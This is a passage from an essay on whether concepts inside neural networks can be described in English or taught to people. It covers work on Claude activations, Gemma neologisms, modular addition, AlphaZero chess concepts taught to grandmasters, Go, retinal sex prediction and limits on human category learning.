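where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many cases. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. On three of Anthropic's Claude models, the method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

English may still be able to express the remaining 20 to 40 percent. The texts are short, the reconstruction is imperfect, and the score was still rising slowly with more training. The shortfall is an upper limit on what this method misses, and it doesn't clearly show how much a better description could convey.

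The part that the method recovers is also hard to interpret. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify an activation without describing it, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book without indicating its subject. The training rewards only reconstruction. The texts stay readable because the models are first trained on ordinary summaries and are penalized for departing from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a king when the original text discusses his dynasty but never mentions him.

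They also have evidence that some descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice, turned both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activity in the direction of the difference. About half the time, the new line ended with a word that fit the edit, usually "mouse" or "house". For that activation, at least, ordinary English conveyed enough to change the rhyme predictably.

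### Teaching a model a new word

Another approach is to give the model a word for the concept and ask what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers froze everything in Gemma and added one new embedding, which started as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word. They then added requests such as "Give me a ~short answer" to questions, where "~short" stands for the new word. A stronger model supplied answers with the desired trait, and training adjusted the new embedding to make those answers more likely and Gemma's usual answers less likely. Each new word had 2,100 training examples, none of which defined it.

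Next, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word and put it through a questionnaire of twelve questions about what such answers are like. Another model condensed the replies into a single instruction. In *plug-in evaluation*, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with a synonym or with that instruction, and measured how much of the behavior came back:

(result − usual behavior) / (behavior in the training examples − usual behavior).

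A score of 100 percent means that the answers show the trait as strongly as the training examples do.

| Trait of the answers | New word | Long self-description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
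| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a paragraph of ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word, and a single English word did much worse. This is the pattern we would expect of unnamed concepts. But it is weaker evidence about machine concepts in general than it looks, because the researchers got the training answers by asking for each trait in English, so English could already state every concept in the table.

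The 127 percent score for wrong answers shows a limit of the measure. A person who followed the self-description would learn to write random words, strings of characters and broken sentences. Such gibberish is certainly wrong, but writing it is not the same as giving an incorrect answer. A high plug-in score shows that a description moves the behavior in the measured direction, but the description can still be of a cruder concept.

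### "Lack" and "like"

Gemma gave the odd synonym "lack" for the single-sentence word in an early version of this experiment. Its explanation, that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", was made up. Yet when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. That closed about 65 percent of the gap to the training answers, which averaged 1.2 sentences. The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

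Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. These words affect the model much as the concept does, but a person would not guess the concept from them. "Lack" would pass a test that used only models as readers, even though it would teach a human reader nothing. A strange description is therefore not evidence that the concept itself is strange.

The word for frequent use of "like" shows the opposite problem. English can state this concept in a few words, such as "use 'like' as often as you can". In the training answers, "like" made up 9 percent of all words, compared with 0.3 percent in Gemma's usual answers. The new word fully reproduced the higher rate, but the long self-description closed only 32 percent of the gap. The description mentions fillers such as "like", but only among instructions to sound solitary and awkward and to reflect on being an artificial entity.

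The solitary tone probably comes from the method, since the new embedding started as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Even the useful part may not be a real self-description. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that the summarizing model simply noticed how often Gemma wrote "like" in its replies. The concept is also not hard for models to pick up. From ten examples in a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 140 percent, well past the target, while Gemma reached 13 percent.

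If researchers had found this concept inside Gemma without knowing its origin, they would have seen a reliable effect, misleading synonyms and a long description that mostly failed, and someone might have called the concept alien. A failed self-description therefore shows only that this model did not describe the concept when questioned in this way. Hewitt notes that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned.

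### A mechanism that needed old mathematics

Sometimes the right words exist but belong to a field nobody has consulted. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. Its internal activity was hard to interpret at first. A hypothetical unit in such a network might peak every 113/14 numbers, or about every 8.07. Someone listing the sums that activate it would see 8, 16 and 24 and try "multiples of 8", but later peaks would fall nearer to 65 and 73 than to 64 and 72.

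Nanda and colleagues found a short description by using Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. The same procedure works with a modulus of 5, where each step around the circle is 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, we start with their angles, 216 and 288 degrees:

3 → (cos 216°, sin 216°) = (−0.81, −0.59)
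4 → (cos 288°, sin 288°) = (0.31, −0.95).

School trigonometry gives the cosine and sine of the combined angle from these four numbers:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59.

The result is the point at 144 degrees, two steps around the circle. This matches 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves 2 after wrapping around at 5.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score that is highest when c matches the sum. For one wave, the score is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where p is the modulus and k is the number of times the wave goes around the circle. The network adds up the scores from several waves. With 3 + 4 modulo 5 and two waves, the scores are:

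| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

A second wave helps because the two waves give high scores to different wrong answers, so their errors partly cancel. With a modulus of 113, a single wave with k = 1 would give the nearest wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost as high as the correct one, so several waves separate the correct answer from the others better than one does.

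None of this required a new concept. Mathematicians had known about Fourier analysis for two centuries, and the trigonometric identities are far older. Realizing that they applied took work. Someone who knows no trigonometry would have to learn some before the description was useful, so the same concept can be statable for a mathematician but only learnable for someone else. A search for existing words should therefore include the technical vocabulary of any field that might be relevant. A labeling model that has seen only a list of active examples may never connect them to the right field.

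### Is the existing vocabulary enough?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim believe understanding AI will require new words, and they consider the objection that existing words are enough. People often extend their knowledge by combining familiar words into longer descriptions, so researchers could do the same for machine concepts.

In their reply, they concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing language, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They object that long descriptions make communication difficult. Someone without the word "house" would have to explain the idea every time it came up, and could not easily go on to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a convincing argument that new words are convenient, but it gives no reason to think English can't state the concepts behind them. Hewitt's later claim that human languages are "not up to the challenge"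 sounds stronger, but the experiments with Gemma support only the argument about convenience.

The best case for new words in those experiments is a concept that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "likely". An answer is likely if Gemini assigns it a higher probability than it assigns a reference answer. This definition is exact, but a reader still can't use it to tell which of two answers qualifies. After training on a new word for the concept, Gemma produced likely answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when it had five examples in the prompt. The new word also worked in combination with others. When the researchers asked for answers that were short, full of numbers and likely, the new words scored 0.48 and the examples scored 0.39. The researchers didn't test the new word against a careful description of what likely answers look like, so the results don't show whether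 such a description exists.

The case also shows that a definition can be accurate without enabling people to recognize instances of the concept. If that definition is the only description anyone has, people can state the concept but can't yet use it, and the next question is whether practice would help.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also argue that familiar words can mislead. Researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and called it the sentiment neuron. People who hear that name may assume that the neuron tracks sentiment as they understand it. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", reminds them that the two may differ but doesn't explain how. To find that out, researchers have to look for texts where the neuron's activation doesn't match people's judgments of sentiment, then try to describe what those texts have in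 common. They will mostly have to use existing words to do so.

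## Testing whether people can learn it

People can have an exact definition of a concept and still be unable to use it, as happened with the answers to which Gemini assigns high probability. Practice might help. In a *teaching test*, researchers measure how well people do on cases of a machine's concept, teach them the concept, and measure them again on cases they haven't seen. If people improve because of what they learned about the concept, it is learnable, even if every attempt to describe it went badly. Most of the work in designing the test goes into showing that this learning caused the improvement.

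### Designing a teaching test

Suppose a network that reads chest X-rays uses a feature that has passed the checks for a real concept, but no description of it works. Before any teaching, researchers ask doctors to judge whether the feature is active in each of forty X-rays, which gives a baseline. Some doctors may already score above chance, in which case they respond to something close to the concept and only lack words for it.

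To learn the concept, doctors could, for example, study labeled examples, read an explanation, or alter an image and watch the feature's activity change. Whatever the method, the second round of testing needs new X-rays, because doctors could memorize the original forty. Some of the new X-rays should distinguish the concept from familiar ones it could be confused with. If the feature tends to be active in older patients, a doctor could do well by judging age, and only X-rays of young patients with the pattern and older patients without it would reveal this.

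Scores also rise for reasons unrelated to the concept. People get used to the task and to the kind of answer the machine favors. Researchers therefore need a control group, picked at random, that spends the same time learning something else, such as a different feature of the same network. The effect of the teaching is then

(taught group after − taught group before) − (control group after − control group before).

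If the taught doctors improve from 52 to 70 percent and the control group improves from 51 to 63, learning the concept accounts for only 6 points of the taught doctors' 18-point gain.

A retest some weeks later shows whether the learning lasts. People can remember a rule of thumb for an afternoon and then forget it. They may also need time before they trust an unfamiliar idea enough to act on it, so the later score can be higher.

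The choice of questions determines which standard of possession the test covers. Having people sort new X-rays tests whether they can recognize cases and apply the concept to new ones. To test reasoning, researchers could ask people what the network would output if a shadow were on the other side of the chest, then edit the image and run the network to check their answers. To test whether people understand why the concept works, researchers could ask them to explain why the pattern goes with the disease, but perhaps nobody can, including the researchers.

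### Michie's ultra-strong machine learning

The idea of grading a machine by what people learn from it goes back to the computer scientist Donald Michie. In 1988 he distinguished weak machine learning, in which a program's performance improves with data, from strong machine learning, in which the program also puts what it has learned into symbols that people can read. For ultra-strong machine learning, people who study the program's output must do better on new cases than people who study the data by themselves. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write this requirement as

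E = τ_ex − τ_h > 0,

where τ_h is the average score on new cases of people who studied the examples alone, and τ_ex is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanation.

Michie's requirement tests whether the explanation helps, not whether people can learn the concept. If both groups start at 50 percent and reach 90, E is zero and the machine isn't ultra-strong, but people have still learned the concept from the examples. Testing whether a concept is learnable also requires people who have studied neither the examples nor the explanation.

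Some machines have met the requirement. Ai and colleagues list three earlier successes, all with systems that learn short logical programs. In one study people learned relational rules, in another a winning strategy for a small game, and in the third the steps of merge sort, a standard way to put a list in order. But people did worse when an explanation took more effort to absorb than the problem took to solve without it.

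In the studies of the game and of merge sort, experts wrote templates that turned the programs into explanations. Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could do this instead. The concept was a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Each circuit had one broken gate, and participants chose which point to test first. The best test splits the suspect gates in half, so that either result clears half of them.

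Choices earned partial credit according to the information they would yield. If p is the smaller share of suspects after the split, the information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, a split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. The researchers rescaled the scores in each problem so that the best available test scored 1.

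The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned from practice problems with feedback, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then worked on 15 problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists, where the same strategy applies. The type of explanation made no significant difference in any of the three domains. Language models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations above the experts' templates from the earlier studies, even though those templates had helped people learn.

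Expert explanations may have helped some participants. Among the 56 who did well on their first problem, those who read the experts' text beat the self-taught group on circuits by about one standard deviation, and those who read the generated text did not. Ai and colleagues found this by splitting the data several ways after the trial, so another trial is needed to confirm it. They suspect that the generated explanations were too long for such a simple task.

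"Test where you can rule out half" is a concept that anyone can state and most people can learn. Yet a trial with 144 people found no benefit from explanations of it that language models had rated highly. If the same trial on an unexplained feature had given the same result, researchers might have attributed the result to the feature itself.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

The AlphaZero study tested chess grandmasters in a similar way, using concepts that nobody had chosen in advance. Schut and colleagues first reported it in 2023. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the results as numbers of puzzles. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), adds details and caveats.

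AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers generated 1,308 of its games and compared two versions from late in its training, one slightly stronger than the other. They kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions preferred different moves and the difference affected the stronger version's evaluation. These positions were likely to involve what AlphaZero had learned last.

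In each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Let z_t⁺ be the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ the activation after t moves of a rejected one. A concept is then a list of numbers v that solves

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T.

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The inequalities require this value to be at least as high all along the preferred line as along the rejected one. They are reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and making it small pushes most entries to zero, so v uses only a few parts of the network's activity. Setting every entry to zero would satisfy the inequalities, so in practice the difference between the two lines' values has to exceed some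 minimum.

A small example shows how the inequalities single out a concept. Suppose activations have three entries, the minimum gap is 1, and the preferred line differs from the rejected one by

(1, 0, −1) after the first move,
(1, 2, 1) after the second.

The list v = (1, 0, 0) gives a gap of 1 both times, and no other list does so with as small a sum. The candidate concept is whatever the first entry tracks. The second entry has the largest difference, but v = (0, 1, 0) fails because it gives no gap after the first move. One layer the researchers searched has 16,384 entries. They also added rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which makes accidental solutions less likely.

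Solving for v doesn't show what it represents. To find out, the researchers looked for other positions in AlphaZero's games where the same v satisfies the same kind of inequalities. They called these positions prototypes and used them as teaching material.

They also ran the procedure on familiar chess ideas to check that it worked. Schut reports that vectors for known concepts satisfied their inequalities in 73 to 100 percent of new positions, depending on the layer and the type of concept. When the researchers pushed the network's activity along the vectors for known strategic themes, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. This is good evidence that the network uses such vectors, at least for concepts people already have.

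### What the filters threw away

Before showing any concepts to grandmasters, Schut and colleagues kept only those that one network could teach another. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, which could play chess but presumably hadn't learned the concept. They used the latest version that chose the same move as the teacher on less than 20 percent of the concept's prototypes. They report that this filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate vectors.

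The 97.6 percent of AlphaZero's concepts that were discarded are not necessarily unteachable. The figure depends on which student was chosen, so the discarded candidates may include many that earlier versions of AlphaZero had already mastered. Others may have fitted only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues don't break the figure down.

The students then trained on some of a concept's prototypes and took a test on the rest. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's moves as answers, improved much less.

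But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions, so the prototypes seem to be good chess lessons in general. Part of the improvement on the concept may therefore have come from playing better chess rather than from learning the concept, and the same could be true of people who study the prototypes.

A second filter looked for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, ran both sets through the network, and extracted the main directions of activity in each. Then they tried to rebuild v from each set of directions:

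novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games).

They kept v only if its novelty was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. The filter was needed because *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that the network contains many human chess concepts, although it never saw a human game. But because the filter compares games rather than what players know, it would classify an idea as novel if every grandmaster knew it but seldom got to play it.

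Together, the two filters kept about 1.7 percent of the candidates (0.024 × 0.729), and the grandmasters saw 13 of the concepts that remained. A neural network had already learned each of those from a small set of examples. This requirement removed concepts that take a million examples to learn, or that examples can't convey, before any person saw them. The method would also have missed concepts that don't lie along a single direction. The grandmasters' results can show that some of AlphaZero's concepts are within human reach, but they can't show what share is beyond it. The requirement may also have removed concepts that people would find easy, since Schut points out that teaching a network may be quite different from teaching a person.

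### Four grandmasters

The four participants were among the strongest chess players in the world. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two had the same set of concepts. The players first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. The split between puzzles used before and after the teaching was random. The players never saw a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

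| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | +11 |

The percentages did not change between the preprint and the journal. The journal's table gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but the 6-point improvement it reports fits 7 of 16, as does the earlier figure of 44 percent.

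All four players improved, but the gains are small when counted in puzzles. A player who learned nothing and had a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would still solve at least two more in the second batch of twelve than in the first about 24 percent of the time. Only the first player's result stands out, because all five of that player's solutions came in the second batch. If the 24 puzzles were equally hard and teaching made no difference, five solutions would all fall in the second batch about 2 percent of the time.

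Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, the ten that changed would split at least that unevenly about 11 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, since the total gain was 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, but the standard error is hard to reconcile with the counts. If each concept is one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors instead of 7, which is encouraging but far from decisive with four people.

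The lack of a control is a bigger problem than the numbers. Schut acknowledges in her thesis that the study did not measure improvement on a concept the players had not been taught. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might just start looking for the odd, slow moves that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level look for hidden ideas all the time and are used to working with chess programs, so such a hint should affect them less than it would weaker players. That is plausible, but the student networks improved on random positions too, and nobody measured whether the grandmasters did.

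There are too few players of this strength to form a proper control group, but each player could have served as their own control. A player could take puzzles on two concepts, study AlphaZero's solutions for only one, and then take new puzzles on both. If scores on both concepts rose equally, the player would have learned AlphaZero's style rather than the concept.

The scoring may also have understated how much the grandmasters learned. In the final round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as a failure. Schut suspects they had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies. They might have done better on a retest some months later, after trying the ideas in their own games.

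### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One of the more successful concepts shows what the players may have learned. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move for White, bringing a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5, and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and stands better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

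The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the player called the bishop move clever because it provokes the pawn, and explained how White could use the pawn later. The player was able to explain in ordinary chess language why the move works in this position, but did not explain the concept itself. To test the player's reasoning, the researchers could have moved the pawn back to h7 and asked whether the sacrifice was still sound.

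It is less clear that the puzzles share a single idea. In another prototype of the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common element as a mix of tactical and strategic play that improves White's pieces and exploits weaknesses, but that description would fit many chess games. They concede that it may not be clear what makes these positions one concept. The player may have learned two or three separate tricks without grasping an idea that connects them.

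### The concept one grandmaster didn't learn

Schut also describes a case where the teaching failed. The concept was to play for space and active pieces while behind in material. In a puzzle before the teaching, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance on the side of Black's king, but missed some of the follow-up, including a quiet queen move that, in the grandmaster's words, "didn't occur to me". In a puzzle after the teaching, AlphaZero again advanced a pawn despite being behind in material, this time on the other side of the board. The grandmaster considered but rejected this move because Black could answer with a rook move that holds on to the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing the pawn.

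Schut concludes that the grandmaster probably did not learn the concept, which may be hard enough to need more examples. Yet the grandmaster understood every part of it, since space, material and active pieces are ordinary chess ideas, and had even looked at the right move. The disagreement was about how much each idea mattered in that position. Four puzzles offer little basis for changing such a judgment, and the failure hardly suggests that the grandmaster couldn't grasp the concept. The grandmaster's earlier success is also a doubtful baseline, because the move was right but the plan behind it only partly matched AlphaZero's.

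Players may sometimes disagree with AlphaZero's choice of move for reasons unrelated to concepts. AlphaZero trained against itself, without a clock and with no reward for winning quickly. People play tired opponents, run short of time and prefer positions where they are less likely to go wrong. A grandmaster could understand AlphaZero's plan completely and still choose a simpler one. Whether players match AlphaZero's move is therefore an imperfect measure of whether they have learned its concept, and it would be better to ask them to predict its move.

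### Go players after AlphaGo

The grandmasters had limited time and could not ask AlphaZero questions, whereas Go players have had years to study AlphaGo's moves. Players are taught as children to play a shoulder hit, which presses a stone diagonally from above, on the third or fourth line from the edge. At move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo broke this rule by playing one on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an interview in which David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, says that people now consider such a move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge.

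Silver gives a broader example from AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games. Go has standard opening sequences for the corners, called joseki, which players have refined over centuries. During 40 days of training, the program discovered the sequences that people use, then replaced some of them with new ones. According to Silver, professionals now study the program's sequences and play them in top competitions.

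A player can memorize a joseki without knowing why it works, though, so the adoption of new sequences is only weak evidence that people have learned the concepts behind them. Their adoption is compatible with Kim's remark that players can explain move 37 in retrospect but don't know how to generalize it. To show that people have done more than copy, we would have to find that they play better in positions they could not have memorized.

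In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a strong Go program to compare each move with the alternatives. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common and were more often good. Players couldn't have learned those moves by memorizing old game records. But they can try out a new move on a program at home before a tournament, so some of the new moves may have been the program's discoveries rather than their own.

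The history of Go also has no control group, and professional play may have improved for other reasons in those years. But unlike the chess study, it involves a whole profession of learners with a strong incentive, free access to the machine and no deadline. A concept that a grandmaster fails to pick up from four examples might be common knowledge after five years of study under those conditions.

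### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Chess and Go players were learning from a machine that outperformed them at something they already did well. Ophthalmologists had a harder start, because they could see no difference between men and women in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites evidence that they do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

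In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, with a score of 0.97. The score is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen photograph of a man's eye as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen photograph of a woman's eye, so guessing would give 0.5. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Others have since come close. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), clinicians trained a network on 84,743 photographs without writing any code and got 0.93. It was right about 87 percent of the time on photographs from the same source, but only 79 percent of the time on a small set from another clinic. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, in *Assessment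 of patient specific information in the wild* (2021), got 0.80 with a varied group of eye patients. So networks can tell sex from these photographs, but how well they do it depends a good deal on whose eyes are in them.

Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained such a network and used visualization tools to look for the parts of the image that affected its output. They then wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. They tested the guesses on new photographs and retested the ones that held up on another set, which left five. For example, male eyes had longer blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

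They then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognize the differences. According to results reprinted in Bownds (2023), *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex*, the specialists did no better before training than chance or 31 people without medical expertise. After training, their performance had improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect.

The retina result is stronger evidence of learning than the chess result. More people took part, and they started from chance, so they had little existing skill that a hint to look harder could bring out. The right answers also came from the patients' records rather than the network's choices, so a correct answer showed more than agreement with the network.

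The learned differences were easy to state. English already had words for long vessels and dark patches, but people didn't know that these features are associated with a person's sex. This resembles the example of surprise and headline clicks, where a familiar concept predicted something unexpected. The doctors still needed more than a list of five items, because they had to learn to see small differences and weigh them against each other.

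The doctors may also have learned only part of what the network uses. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes an earlier attempt to tell the sex of young adults from measurements that ophthalmologists can name, such as the shape of the optic disc, the color around it and the path of an artery. A simple statistical formula that combined them scored 0.78, well below the best networks, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the photographs came from different people. The networks may measure the same things more precisely, or they may use something that nobody has described. Researchers could find out by editing the photographs to remove the known differences and running the network again. If it could still tell men's eyes from women's, it would be using something else, which researchers could then try to teach.

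## Judging whether a failure to learn shows a human limit

Suppose the doctors in the X-ray example score no better on new images after the teaching than before. This shows only that these doctors did not learn the network's concept from that material in the time they had. They might still learn it from other lessons or with more time. Calling the concept inaccessible to people is a claim about everyone, including people nobody has tested, and about lessons nobody has written.

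If a share p of doctors could learn the concept, the chance that 20 randomly chosen doctors would all fail is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 14 percent, so 20 failures are compatible with one doctor in seven being able to learn it. With 300 failures, the compatible share drops to about 1 percent, which would still be many people. A single person who learned the concept would refute the claim that no human can learn it.

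### Rival explanations

Most failures have a duller cause than a limit of the human mind.

| Rival explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Poor teaching | The same lessons succeed with a familiar concept of similar complexity, and quite different lessons also fail |
| Wrong learners | Experts fail, and so do novices who have no habits to unlearn |
| Too little time | Scores level off long before the teaching ends and have not risen at a later retest |
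| Missing background theory | Learners pass a test on everything the concept is thought to depend on, and still fail |
| No aids | Learners fail even with paper, software and free access to the network |

Testing a familiar concept is probably the easiest of these checks, and researchers should do it every time. In the circuit trial, explanations failed to help with a strategy that most people can learn, so a failure to learn from explanations does not by itself show a human limit.

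Expertise can make a new concept harder to learn. The grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance relied on long experience with material and rooks, and a strong junior might have had less to overcome. A plateau can also be mistaken for a limit. In the 1890s William Bryan and Noble Harter reported that people learning to receive telegraph messages stopped improving for weeks and then began improving again, apparently once they heard whole words instead of letters.

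Unlike the other explanations in the table, missing theory can't be fully excluded by any experiment, because researchers can teach only theory that already exists. Someone who studied the modular addition network before Fourier would have found an orderly mechanism but would have had no way to describe it. Researchers therefore can't show a human limit just by ruling out other explanations. They also need a positive reason to expect failure, such as a measured human capacity that the concept exceeds.

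### Six ways to sort eight objects

Psychologists have measured how the logical form of a category affects how hard it is to learn. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published experiments with objects that varied in three ways, for example small or large, black or white, triangle or square. That gives eight objects, and there are 70 ways to pick four of them to form a category. The 70 reduce to six types if we ignore which particular features play which role.

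| Type | Example of a category | Length of shortest formula |
|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 |
| III | Small black objects and large triangles | 4 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of: small, black, triangle | 5 |
| V | Black objects, except that among large squares the white one belongs | 6 |
| VI | Objects with an odd number of: small, black, triangle | 10 |

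People learned type I fastest, then type II, then types III to V at about the same rate, and type VI last.

The last column counts the features in the shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not" (with "white" for "not black", and so on). To work out type II by hand, start by listing its members in full:

(black and triangle and small) or (black and triangle and large) or (white and square and small) or (white and square and large).

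That is 12 features. Size makes no difference in either pair, so it drops out, which leaves

(black and triangle) or (white and square),

with a length of 4. Type VI hardly shrinks at all, because changing any one feature of any object moves it in or out of the category. The best formula is

black and [(small and triangle) or (large and square)], or white and [(small and square) or (large and triangle)].

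Jacob Feldman (2000) tested 41 types of category, far more than anyone before him, and found that difficulty rose in proportion to the length of the shortest formula for the category, which he called its Boolean complexity. Roughly, the less a category can be compressed, the harder it is to learn. The law isn't exact. Feldman used an approximate method to shorten formulas and got a length of 6 for each of types III, IV and V, which fits the order of difficulty. The true minimum for type III is 4, the same as for type II, although people learned type II faster. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reported in 2013 that even the advantage of type II depends on instructions that encourage people to look for rules, so some of a category's apparent difficulty comes from how it is taught.

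More importantly, people learned all six types. Type VI took longer because they more or less had to memorize it. The table's description of type VI is short because it uses the English word "odd", which the formulas were not allowed to use. A vocabulary with the right term can make a complex category simple. Boolean complexity therefore predicts how much effort a category takes in a given vocabulary, but it does not identify a point at which learning becomes impossible.

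### Four variables at once

There may be a firmer limit on how many things a person can relate to one another at once. Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), using graphs of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a high dose of a drug might help more than a low dose, and the difference might be larger in women than in men. In a three-way interaction, that gap between the sexes would also depend on age. Each added variable doubles the number of bars in the graph, so a four-way interaction has 16 and a five-way interaction has 32.

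The participants were used to interpreting such data. They had to complete a verbal description of each graph by choosing words such as "greater" or "smaller". Halford and colleagues chose interactions because the variables have to be considered together, which makes the problem hard to split into easier parts. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and with five variables participants did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process interactions among about four variables at most.

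That limit is real and low, and any interesting concept in a large network may well involve more than four variables. But the same people could have found the five-way interaction on paper by writing down the 32 values, giving each a minus sign if an odd number of the variables were at their second level, and adding them up. The sum gives the size and direction of the interaction, and calculating it never requires thinking about more than two numbers at a time.

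In Halford's broader theory, people can work through a problem in steps or combine several variables into one. A driver thinks about speed as a single quantity, though it relates distance to time, and considers the two separately only when necessary. A concept with forty variables would exceed human capacity only if nobody could divide it into manageable steps or combine its variables without losing what made it useful.

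### Patterns that people do not see

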